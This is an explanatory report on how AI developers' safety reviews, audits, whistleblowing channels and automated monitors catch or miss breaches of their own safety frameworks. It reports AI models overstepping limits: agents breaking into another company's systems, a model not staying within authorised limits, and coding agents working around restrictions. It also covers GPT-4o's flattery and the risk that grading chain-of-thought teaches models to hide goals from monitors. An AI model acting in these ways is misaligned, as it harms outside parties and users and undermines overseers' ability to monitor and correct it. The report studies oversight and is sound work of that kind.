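Microsoft's case studies describe how advice and review changed two products. Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiology report, and the main risk was that it would write something the radiologist's findings didn't support. To meet the Sensitive Uses team's requirements, the developers left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being filed without a radiologist's approval. During the review of Copilot Voice, a talking version of Microsoft's assistant, the developers added a mechanism that blocks output that sounds too different from the approved voices, to keep the product from imitating a real person.

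Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through the same kind of review before its general release in June 2026. It asks for the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions.

Microsoft chose these examples, and its developers might have added some of the safeguards without the review. For example, a company selling software to hospitals has good commercial reasons to keep a radiologist in charge. Microsoft also claimed in 2023 that it had declined to build and deploy some AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Refusals are better evidence that a review has power, but the transparency reports give the number of cases the company reviewed, not how many it refused, delayed or changed.

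The clearest public example of a developer holding back a finished model is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The decision fits OpenAI's framework. One way to argue that a highly capable model is safe is to show that it consistently follows instructions, and these test results undermined that argument. The stakes were also high, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company had already placed the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This means GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

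It is harder to know how much the review influenced the decision to hold the model back. Executives might have done so whatever the advisory group recommended, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July and OpenAI had already paused some training after incidents that a later section covers. Stopping a public release also doesn't remove the risk from internal deployment, since a model can exceed its authority on the developer's own network.

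### Launches that bypassed review

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review such deployments. In June 2024 the New York Times reported, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that the tests had included results from an early version of the model. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

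By that account, the test was a compliance breach because it went ahead without a required approval. The later approval suggests an earlier review might not have stopped the test, though the board may have found it awkward to reject one that had already happened.

The xAI case involved a much smaller change. In May 2025 someone altered the standing instructions for Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorised, broke its internal policies and bypassed its review process for such instructions. It did not name the person, but it promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, which suggests that an employee was responsible.

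In both breaches, nobody brought the launch to the reviewers, so spending more time on each review would not have helped. A technical control that stops employees from skipping review could have prevented them, such as a publishing system that rejects any change to a chatbot's instructions without a second person's approval. xAI combined this kind of control with two detection measures: a public copy of Grok's instructions and a team to watch its answers around the clock.

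### A launch that went ahead despite warnings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged users' anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the decision in a post the following week.

The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests for release measured flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the expert testers' impressions, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

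This was poor judgement but, on OpenAI's account, not a compliance breach. No rule required OpenAI to stop a launch because testers had doubts. The update probably also fell outside the Safety Advisory Group's remit, because the framework covers smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and flattery isn't one of the risks it tracks. The reviewers had noticed the problem, so a longer review would have helped only if it had produced evidence that the executives found more convincing.

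OpenAI afterwards said that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the model's test scores were good. The same decision today could therefore break an internal rule. It can be harder than this to tell a breach from a bad judgement, as in the dispute, covered in a later section, over whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

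### Why published cases give no success rate

A breach that advice prevents leaves little trace, so counting the Astra decision as a success and the other three cases as failures doesn't show how often review works. For example, a compliance officer might notice in week 2 that the hacking test is scheduled too late and ask the testers to move it. They change a date in a calendar and nobody reports it. Even then, nobody can be sure that the testers wouldn't have noticed the problem themselves.

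Suppose a company plans 100 launches that would each involve a breach without review. Reviewers stop 90 of them, and ten go ahead. Journalists learn about five of the ten, and the company announces one of the 90. The public record then shows one success and five failures, a success rate of 17%, when the true rate is 90%.

The bias can also go the other way. Suppose another company's reviewers stop only ten of the 100, and the company publishes all ten as case studies. If outsiders discover five of the 90 breaches that went ahead, the public record shows ten successes out of 15, or 67%, when the true rate is 10%. This company's review would then appear better than the first company's, even though it is worse.

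The known cases are more useful for showing how review can fail. People may not submit a launch for review, as with Bing and Grok, or may submit it and then discount the reviewers' warnings, as with GPT-4o. It is probably also common for reviewers to examine a launch and miss the problem, but none of these four cases is an example.

### What a developer could record

A developer could learn much more from its own launches by writing down each project's plan before the compliance officer sees it, then listing after the launch what changed because of her advice. Someone who wasn't involved and doesn't know what the officer recommended could then judge whether the original plan would have led to a breach. That judgement could be wrong, but it would be better evidence than the officer's own estimate of how many breaches she had prevented.

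Test results from before and after a change are stronger evidence. Microsoft reported that in its tests Phi-4-multimodal, a small model that accepts speech, inferred sensitive attributes such as personality or country of origin from a speaker's voice 27% of the time. Adding an instruction not to do so reduced this to 0.4%. A compliance team could record before-and-after results for each safeguard it recommends.

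Delayed launches are easy to count, and each entry should include the reason for the delay. A two-week delay is a drawback of the review process if the reviewer was busy, but a benefit if engineers used the time to fix a dangerous fault. A total count would mix the two.

The company should also record the advice it rejects, because in those cases it learns what happens without the recommended change, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If rejected warnings often turn out to be right, executives should give future warnings more weight. Executives are more likely to reject weak advice, however, so these outcomes may make the advisers look worse than they are.

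Microsoft said it reviewed its 365 Copilot assistant with responsible-AI experts before each release cycle and held separate privacy and security reviews. But outside researchers later found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without the main audit log recording it. Microsoft said that another logging system had captured the activity, so it could search more than 90 million log entries, and that it found no evidence of harm to customers. When a flaw like this is found after release, the developer should trace it back to the relevant review and ask whether the reviewer could have found it.

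Comparing reviewed launches with unreviewed ones can make review look harmful even when it prevents breaches, because the reviewed launches may have been riskier to begin with. Suppose a company reviews its twenty riskiest launches and later finds breaches in four of them (20%). It also finds a breach in one of ten minor launches that it did not review (10%). The breach rate is twice as high among the reviewed launches, but without review ten of them might have had breaches. The company would also have to search both groups equally hard, because a reviewed launch comes with a file that makes breaches easier to find.

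Random assignment would solve the first problem. The hypothetical company would need about forty years to test a new kind of review on 1,220 launches. Microsoft does nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews a year, so if its breach rates were similar, it could run the same test in about six months. It could compare its usual review with a longer one, so no product would have to go unreviewed.

### The case for reviewing earlier

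The main argument for more review is that a check before public release comes too late for many risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls on OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model widely.

OpenAI's own rules could leave out an ordinary coding agent that only its staff use. The Preparedness Framework covers internal agents if they are much more capable than earlier ones. The newer Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" those it uses internally, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

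The institute's index relies on the judgement of seven experts, who read public documents and companies' answers to a survey. It doesn't measure whether companies with better grades have fewer breaches. Its reasoning about timing is still sound, because an agent with access to internal systems can do damage before any customer uses it. Some of its reviewers also argued that "detection is not prevention", and so questioned the industry's reliance on studying and monitoring models' reasoning.

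In September 2026 OpenAI proposed an even earlier check, a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose. Engineers use them for nuclear plants and railways. The idea makes sense if an agent can reach outside systems during training, because a breach could then happen before the release review.

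Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a safety case at this stage would have to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do and on tests of the environment that will contain it. The tests are better evidence, because engineers can try to break out of a test network before they put an agent in it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows a similar order, with isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse after release.

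### Delay, competition and dependent advisers

More review slows work. When OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026, it delayed some training runs until they met the new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that however long this took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

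Part of this loss depends on when the developer learns about the problem. Suppose the hypothetical company stops its engineers from using the coding agent until the hacking test in week 10. If the agent would have saved 100 engineers two hours a week each, they lose 400 hours over the two-week wait, or about ten person-weeks. Had a compliance officer raised the problem in week 2, the testers might have moved the test with little disruption. Early advice can reduce the delay from a later review, but only if the officer has time to attend the meetings and the problem is foreseeable.

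Competition can tempt developers to weaken their reviews. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to conclude that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and still protect its model better than the rival does. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when risks become too high, with some citing their competitors. Reviewers therefore have fewer or weaker promises to hold these companies to.

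When OpenAI restructured, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the company's mission, and not profit, in decisions on safety and security, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But executives make the launch decisions first, and the directors can reverse a decision only after they find out about a problem.

Advisers may also hesitate to oppose the people who control their careers. Members of OpenAI's advisory group need the chief executive's approval to serve another year. Pollution auditors in Gujarat similarly depended on the plants they audited, and they reported far more honestly once the plants no longer chose or paid them. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's staff share the risk of a bad launch and some joined to prevent one. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its executives'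 power to override the group. That would give the group's advice more force, but members would still depend on the chief executive for their seats unless the board appointed them.

The evidence that reviewers see has a similar weakness, because much safety testing still happens inside the companies that build the models (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). At Microsoft, the team that built Copilot Cowork also ran its custom safety tests. Someone else needs to check such results, as with the self-reported income in the Danish tax audits.

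Complete independence would also have drawbacks. Product teams are more likely to bring half-finished plans to a colleague they know than to an inspector, and advice is most useful while the plans are still easy to change. A developer could have an adviser work closely with each product team and someone else approve the launch. If a compliance team is too small to separate the two roles permanently, its officers could swap projects for the final approval, though each would need time to learn an unfamiliar project.

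## How breaches at AI developers have come to light

Reviewers can't stop a breach nobody tells them about, so a developer also depends on someone noticing it later. In the known cases, the company itself, outside groups and employees have all reported breaches. Software has also detected at least one lapse, the grading of models' written reasoning during training, which the next section covers.

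### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. When it replaced that version in October 2024, it admitted that it had not always followed the policy. It had finished one set of safety tests three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to provisional tests. Some tests had also left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

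The late tests probably mattered little, since the policy called for new ones about every three months. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. One standard technique is to let the model try a task several times and keep the best attempt. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An attacker can usually try again, so the higher figure is closer to the real danger.

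A late test is also easier to find than a weak one. Anyone who compares a calendar with the policy can spot a late test. A weak test produces an ordinary-looking score, and only someone who knows how to test models would see that it is too low. A compliance officer who checks that every promised test took place would miss the weakness.

Anthropic chose what to look for, decided how serious the lapses were and wrote the public account. It deserves some credit for publishing the lapses when no law required it to. Under SB 53, publishing a similar list today could amount to admitting that the company broke the law. That risk gives the company less reason to look for lapses, as in Arlen's theory.

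The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, provides for outside review of the company's risk reports and sets out how to select the reviewers and what access they get. Reviewers with testing experience could catch a weak test, but they may not notice one that was run late unless someone asks them to check the schedule.

### A dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework

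In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As a precaution, it treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows AI companies' promises, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required. These were safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

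OpenAI denied this. It said the framework required those safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that autonomy, but acknowledged the framework's wording was ambiguous. Critics replied that the text was clear and that OpenAI should have changed it before the release if it meant something else.

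If the Midas Project is right, the release may have broken SB 53 as well as OpenAI's promise. The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about both what the framework meant and what the model could do. Outsiders can read the framework but have much less evidence about the model's autonomy. Even if OpenAI had always intended its reading of the framework, that reading would have been more convincing if OpenAI had documented it before the launch.

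The Midas Project made its case by comparing documents OpenAI had published. This kind of checking takes few resources and doesn't need the company's permission, but it can only find breaches that show up in public documents. A developer that published a vaguer framework and a shorter safety report would have given the group less to compare.

### A resignation over culture

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that the main problem was OpenAI's culture and that another rule would not fix it.

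Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes much of the essay. Robinson wanted AI companies to "run like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with several layers of protection so one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before companies build much more capable systems.

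According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, Robinson particularly criticised "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system, finds problems and then strengthens its safeguards. This approach relies on detection and works well while failures are small and reversible, but Robinson argued that failures could become more serious as models become more capable. In the earlier formula, more serious failures mean a larger immediate harm *H*, which makes prevention more valuable.

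Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now works on outside audits, wrote that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that it had been a great success, and that if further scaling is too dangerous, companies will have learned this from deploying their models. Brundage answered that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but that releasing a product with known flaws only gets it out sooner. That distinction seems right, because releasing a product after finding a flaw mainly adds harm.

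Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said that the core of Robinson's criticism was correct and that practices suited to the models of a year ago were no longer enough. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which gives that last claim some support.

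Robinson saw many launches from the inside, so his account is more valuable than an outsider's impression. But it is one person's account, and people who resign in protest are likely to be unhappier than those who stay. Those who stay may also own shares, which would give them a reason to keep quiet.

Culture and rules are hard to separate. Nuclear plants and airports run on many rules, such as requiring two people to approve a dangerous step, but culture determines whether the second person checks the step or just signs. In the surveys of compliance programmes, management's commitment also seemed to matter as much as formal procedures. An auditor can easily confirm that there are two signatures, but would have to talk to staff to learn whether the second person really checks.

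### Anthropic's reporting policy, step by step

Developers also have reporting channels, which let employees raise concerns without giving up their jobs. In December 2025, Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, describes how the policy works.

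An Anthropic engineer who discovers that her team skipped a promised safety test can use the policy, because it is written for employees and board members. It also seems to cover research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models, but AIWI was still trying to establish how far it extends to them and to other non-employees who work for the company.

She can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside firm's reporting system, but she may still be identifiable. If only three people knew about the skipped test, her manager could probably guess who reported it.

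Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was still Jared Kaplan at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they concern his own behaviour. Because Kaplan is also chief science officer, it may be unclear whether a complaint about work he oversees concerns his behaviour. The president, Daniela Amodei, is one of his co-founders. A nervous employee would find it easier to trust a route to an independent director.

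The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force committed Anthropic to investigate reports, correct any breach it confirmed and document what it did. It also required the Responsible Scaling Officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases. Since January 2026, SB 53 has also required monthly updates on reports the law covers.

Anthropic promises not to retaliate, and it considers internal reports about its framework legally protected. AIWI could not yet identify the law that supports this claim. If a court disagreed with it, an engineer who had made such a report would have to rely on the company's promise.

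Anthropic has also committed to using monitoring and internal and external reviews to check whether the policy works. AIWI believes that no other leading AI company had made this commitment publicly. The group would like Anthropic to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often retaliation occurs and how satisfied whistleblowers are. These figures would need careful interpretation, because research on hotlines suggests that a low number of reports can be a bad sign.

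The policy's biggest gap is that it covers only the safety framework. Anthropic handles other misconduct and breaches of the law under policies it had not published. An engineer who learned that a colleague had given a coding agent the password to a forbidden database would have to work out whether this broke the framework or just an access rule before she knew which policy applied. Anthropic could avoid this by accepting all reports in one place and sorting them itself.

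OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy before Anthropic did, in October 2024, after a series of scandals that year. AIWI praises Anthropic for being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. This praise is a little generous, because SB 53 was about to require an anonymous channel, although it didn't require Anthropic to publish its policy. As of December 2025, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published none or only fragments of their staff policies, so these could not be compared.

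AIWI also cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards people who report financial misconduct. In 2021, 75% of those whose cases succeeded had first reported the problem inside their company. Of the retaliation cases the commission documented, 95% involved people who had reported internally first. The two figures cover different groups, so they don't show how often internal reports lead to retaliation. But an employer can't retaliate over a report it doesn't know about, and the 95% figure is a good reason for staff to ask how anonymous a reporting channel is.

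Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the dismissals were fair, but even if they were, staff may now be more careful about taking a concern outside the company, which would make a trustworthy internal channel more important.

### Breaches missing from the record

Known breaches are an unreliable basis for comparing developers, because the count also depends on how many breaches each developer finds and publishes. Suppose one company has ten breaches in a year, finds eight and publishes them all. Another has forty, finds five and publishes one. The first company looks eight times worse, although it had a quarter as many breaches and found a much larger share of them. If customers and regulators punish companies for publishing more breaches, the first company will learn to publish fewer.

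The record therefore can't show which developer breaks its rules least, or whether staff find more breaches than outsiders do. It also provides little evidence of how long breaches go undetected, because companies rarely publish when a breach began.

A developer could estimate the number of undetected breaches by having two teams search separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose an internal auditor finds 12 breaches, an outside reviewer finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The reviewer found half of the auditor's 12. If the reviewer also found half of all the breaches, there were 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different breaches, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

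The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a breach more likely to be on the other. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious breaches, which makes the estimate too low. A breach that executives hide well would appear on neither list and would barely affect the calculation. Still, a rough estimate is better than assuming there were no other breaches, and it requires two searches that most developers don't yet do.

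### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, was among the first to argue, in a 2024 paper, that AI developers should have an internal audit function. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) considered what internal auditors should examine, who should do the audits and how often, and what the auditors should be able to see. They found little evidence that existing external checks cover whether companies follow their safety frameworks.

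Auditors could examine the models, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what a model can do. They could examine the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logs and incident response, or how the company makes decisions, including whether the board receives accurate information before a launch.

Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay relevant longer, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had written policies on security risks but failed to fix known flaws, which attackers exploited in 2017. An audit of decision-making might have clarified the disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework, but it would probably have missed Anthropic's weak tests.

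In-house auditors know the company and can work without sharing its secrets with another firm. But outsiders may not trust them, and an auditor who recently worked on the safety team may end up checking her own work. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and needs access to sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on the staff who brings in specialists when necessary. A company can also change the arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

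Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so three could be released between yearly audits. More frequent audits would take more time from the engineers and safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. A company could instead order a quick review after an incident, but even that takes six to eight weeks. In the invented twelve-week launch, a review that began in week 8, when the engineers started using the coding agent, would end in week 14 at the earliest, two weeks after the public release.

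Continuous automated checks would shorten the delay. They take a lot of work to set up, and someone has to audit the checking software. Gomez and colleagues recommend them mainly for controls such as access and logging, which leave records that software can read.

How much an audit can establish depends on the auditors' access. They can learn from an organisation chart who was supposed to approve a launch, but they need records and interviews to find out whether those people did. Auditors of Boeing's 737 MAX found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Full technical access would let auditors check for similar failures at an AI developer, but would also create another way for model weights or security details to leak.

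Developers can reduce the risk of exposing secrets by restricting outside reviewers' access. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, access to the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage mainly through the company's answers to detailed questions, without inspecting most of the sensitive evidence. That kept secrets safer, but METR had to rely on the answers being accurate. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors who can't see the technical evidence should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

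Schuett warned that audits could conflict with fast release schedules, that people with the right skills are rare, and that it is hard for auditors to stay independent in a company run by its founders. The last problem seems the hardest to solve, because formally reporting to the board helps little if the board defers to the founders.

### Third-party compliance review

A founder has less power over an auditor who works for someone else. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an outside body check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The review would not judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company with weak promises could pass easily.

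No existing type of firm has all the necessary skills. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of checking compliance and protecting confidential information, but they know little about the most advanced AI. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but had no experience of compliance reviews when Homewood and colleagues published their paper. The paper suggests combining the two, with the accounting firm in charge.

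The reviewer then has to turn broad promises into things that can be checked. For example, if a framework promises that the argument for a model's safety will stay accurate after release, the company could appoint two people to monitor the argument and hold a meeting after each release to update it. The reviewer can check whether the company did both. A useful control for the hypothetical company would be to bar engineers from using a new agent until someone has signed the results of the hacking test.

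Writing such controls would expose vague commitments before they cause a dispute. Homewood and colleagues also want reviewers to list the commitments that are too unclear to check. If a reviewer had asked OpenAI in 2025 whether its safeguards depended on both cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the company could have clarified this before GPT-5.3-Codex made the answer commercially important.

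The paper offers companies minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of a review. In the minimal version, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes and compares them with the framework as written. The company announces that the review took place and doesn't have to delay anything if it fails the review. Such a review would have little chance of finding a breach. It would probably have missed Anthropic's late and weak tests, because neither would normally appear in those documents.

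The more ambitious version of the review includes internal procedures, staff interviews, a short list of controls and a yearly schedule. The company publishes the overall result and delays certain work until it has fixed failures in a few key areas. The delay gives the company a reason to take the review seriously, but it also gives managers a reason to dispute the findings or rush the fixes.

Outside reviewers could create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Reviewers may also go easy on a large client. Staff may not speak up because they fear retaliation, believe that nothing will change, or own shares that would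 lose value if a launch were delayed.

Staff tend to behave better when they expect a review, so it makes sense to hold reviews when good behaviour matters most. This gives reviews triggered by a launch or an incident an advantage over yearly ones. But a company that goes a long time between such events could go just as long without a check, so it would need some scheduled reviews too.

### Levels of assurance

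"Audit" can mean a few weeks of testing or years of unrestricted access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a little non-public information about it | Already possible |
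| 2, moderate | At least months | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, staff across the company | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to investigate any concern | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All systems, hardware and governance, in order to detect active deception | Not yet |

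Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI generally and recommend that the leading companies adopt the second soon. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor might approve the public version of a model while engineers use a more dangerous version with fewer restrictions. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since a company might give a system a new tool the day after an auditor tests it.

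Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find deliberate deception. They would suit a case like Anthropic's late and weak tests, but probably not one in which executives knowingly hid a missing test. The levels designed to detect deception don't exist yet, so for now a breach by management is most likely to come to light because an employee speaks up.

The three proposals are not independent. Brundage and Schuett both worked on the paper about third-party reviews. That paper's lead author also worked on the paper about assurance levels and advised the team that wrote about internal audit. Some contributors work for organisations that could be paid to do the audits. These ties make the agreement among the proposals weaker evidence than it looks, though they don't make the proposals wrong. No one has tested any of the proposals by comparing the number of breaches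 before and after a developer adopts it.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having outside researchers, called embedded evaluators, work inside their companies. Anthropic says the evaluators will have access similar to an employee's, so they can watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator present during training could notice an untested model in internal use weeks before a yearly reviewer arrived.

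By early October 2026, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Homewood and colleagues had given similar advice on choosing a reviewer.

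The Gujarat audit trial supports the critics, because Anthropic chose its evaluator and will pay it, just as the plants chose and paid their auditors under the old rules. Accenture has a larger reputation to protect than those auditors did, but it could lose more than a single fee if it upsets Anthropic. Even if Faculty's staff are entirely honest, they could find it hard to convince anyone that they are.

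Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would remove the fee but leave the company in control of access. Tom's Guide notes that developers still have considerable influence over which risks outsiders investigate and what they publish. METR received no payment for its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary. The assessment covered only whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR stated that it did not assess whether the model keeps to its intended goals and limits.

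METR has had a broader role after incidents. With Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, it documented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and it is now investigating intrusions by Anthropic's models. It proposes to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. Embedded evaluators could do the same work before an incident, provided they can choose what to examine and can report a serious problem without the developer's permission.

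## What automated monitoring has been shown to do

Software can examine nearly all of the millions of tasks that a developer's models carry out, while an evaluator who reads transcripts and interviews staff can follow only a few. In 2026, an automated scan uncovered a breach at OpenAI that had affected the training of several released models.

### A breach in the training process

OpenAI's reasoning models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. People and monitoring software read this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader scores the reasoning as well as the result, the model may learn to misbehave without revealing it in the reasoning. OpenAI therefore had a policy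 against grading the reasoning directly.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found training runs that had accidentally broken the policy against grading chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL). The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI had already released the affected models, so the system found the breaches too late to prevent them.

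More advice would probably not have helped, because OpenAI already had the policy and broke it unintentionally. Staff were also unlikely to report the breach, because in a large training system it is easy to overlook which text a grader can see. The scan succeeded because the rule was precise enough for software to check against records of past runs. A developer that builds a new detector should also run it on old records, as OpenAI did.

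OpenAI found "no clear reductions" in how well people and software could monitor the models' reasoning, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, which mostly agreed. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* gives two main pieces of evidence. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of how easy the models were to monitor stayed fairly constant during the affected training. To check this, OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

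The reviewer estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of what the breach would otherwise have added to his concern about releasing the models. The rest was about effects too small for these measurements to detect. The graders with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, that would be only 15 in a million of all attempts. But the training was so extensive that even so few might have taught the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something of this kind at roughly 3%.

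Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of their RL episodes. The two mistakes suggest that a written rule isn't enough to control a complicated training system. The 8% and 1.5% figures don't show which mistake did more damage, because that depends on how strongly the graders reacted to what they saw. OpenAI has promised better internal processes to prevent a repeat, and the scan could become one of them if it checks each run before training starts.

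### Watching coding agents at work

The scan looked for one specific error in past training runs. OpenAI also monitors the coding agents that its staff use every day, and it published figures on this monitoring in March 2026. The monitor, which was then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads what an agent saw, what it did and the reasoning it wrote. Because the monitor reads that reasoning, its usefulness depends partly on the training rule that OpenAI had broken.

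OpenAI's monitoring covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and people reviewed the more serious alerts within about 30 minutes. Across tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. OpenAI said that agents were sometimes too quick to work around restrictions to finish a task, but that it had found no sabotage.

These figures show that a developer can monitor its agents on this scale without overwhelming its staff with serious alerts. If the total was 20 million sessions, one in 20,000 raised a moderate alert. Even if all of those alerts were false, the false alarm rate at that level was only 0.005%. But a monitor that misses most breaches would also raise few alerts, so the figures don't measure the monitor's sensitivity, which is the share of real breaches it catches.

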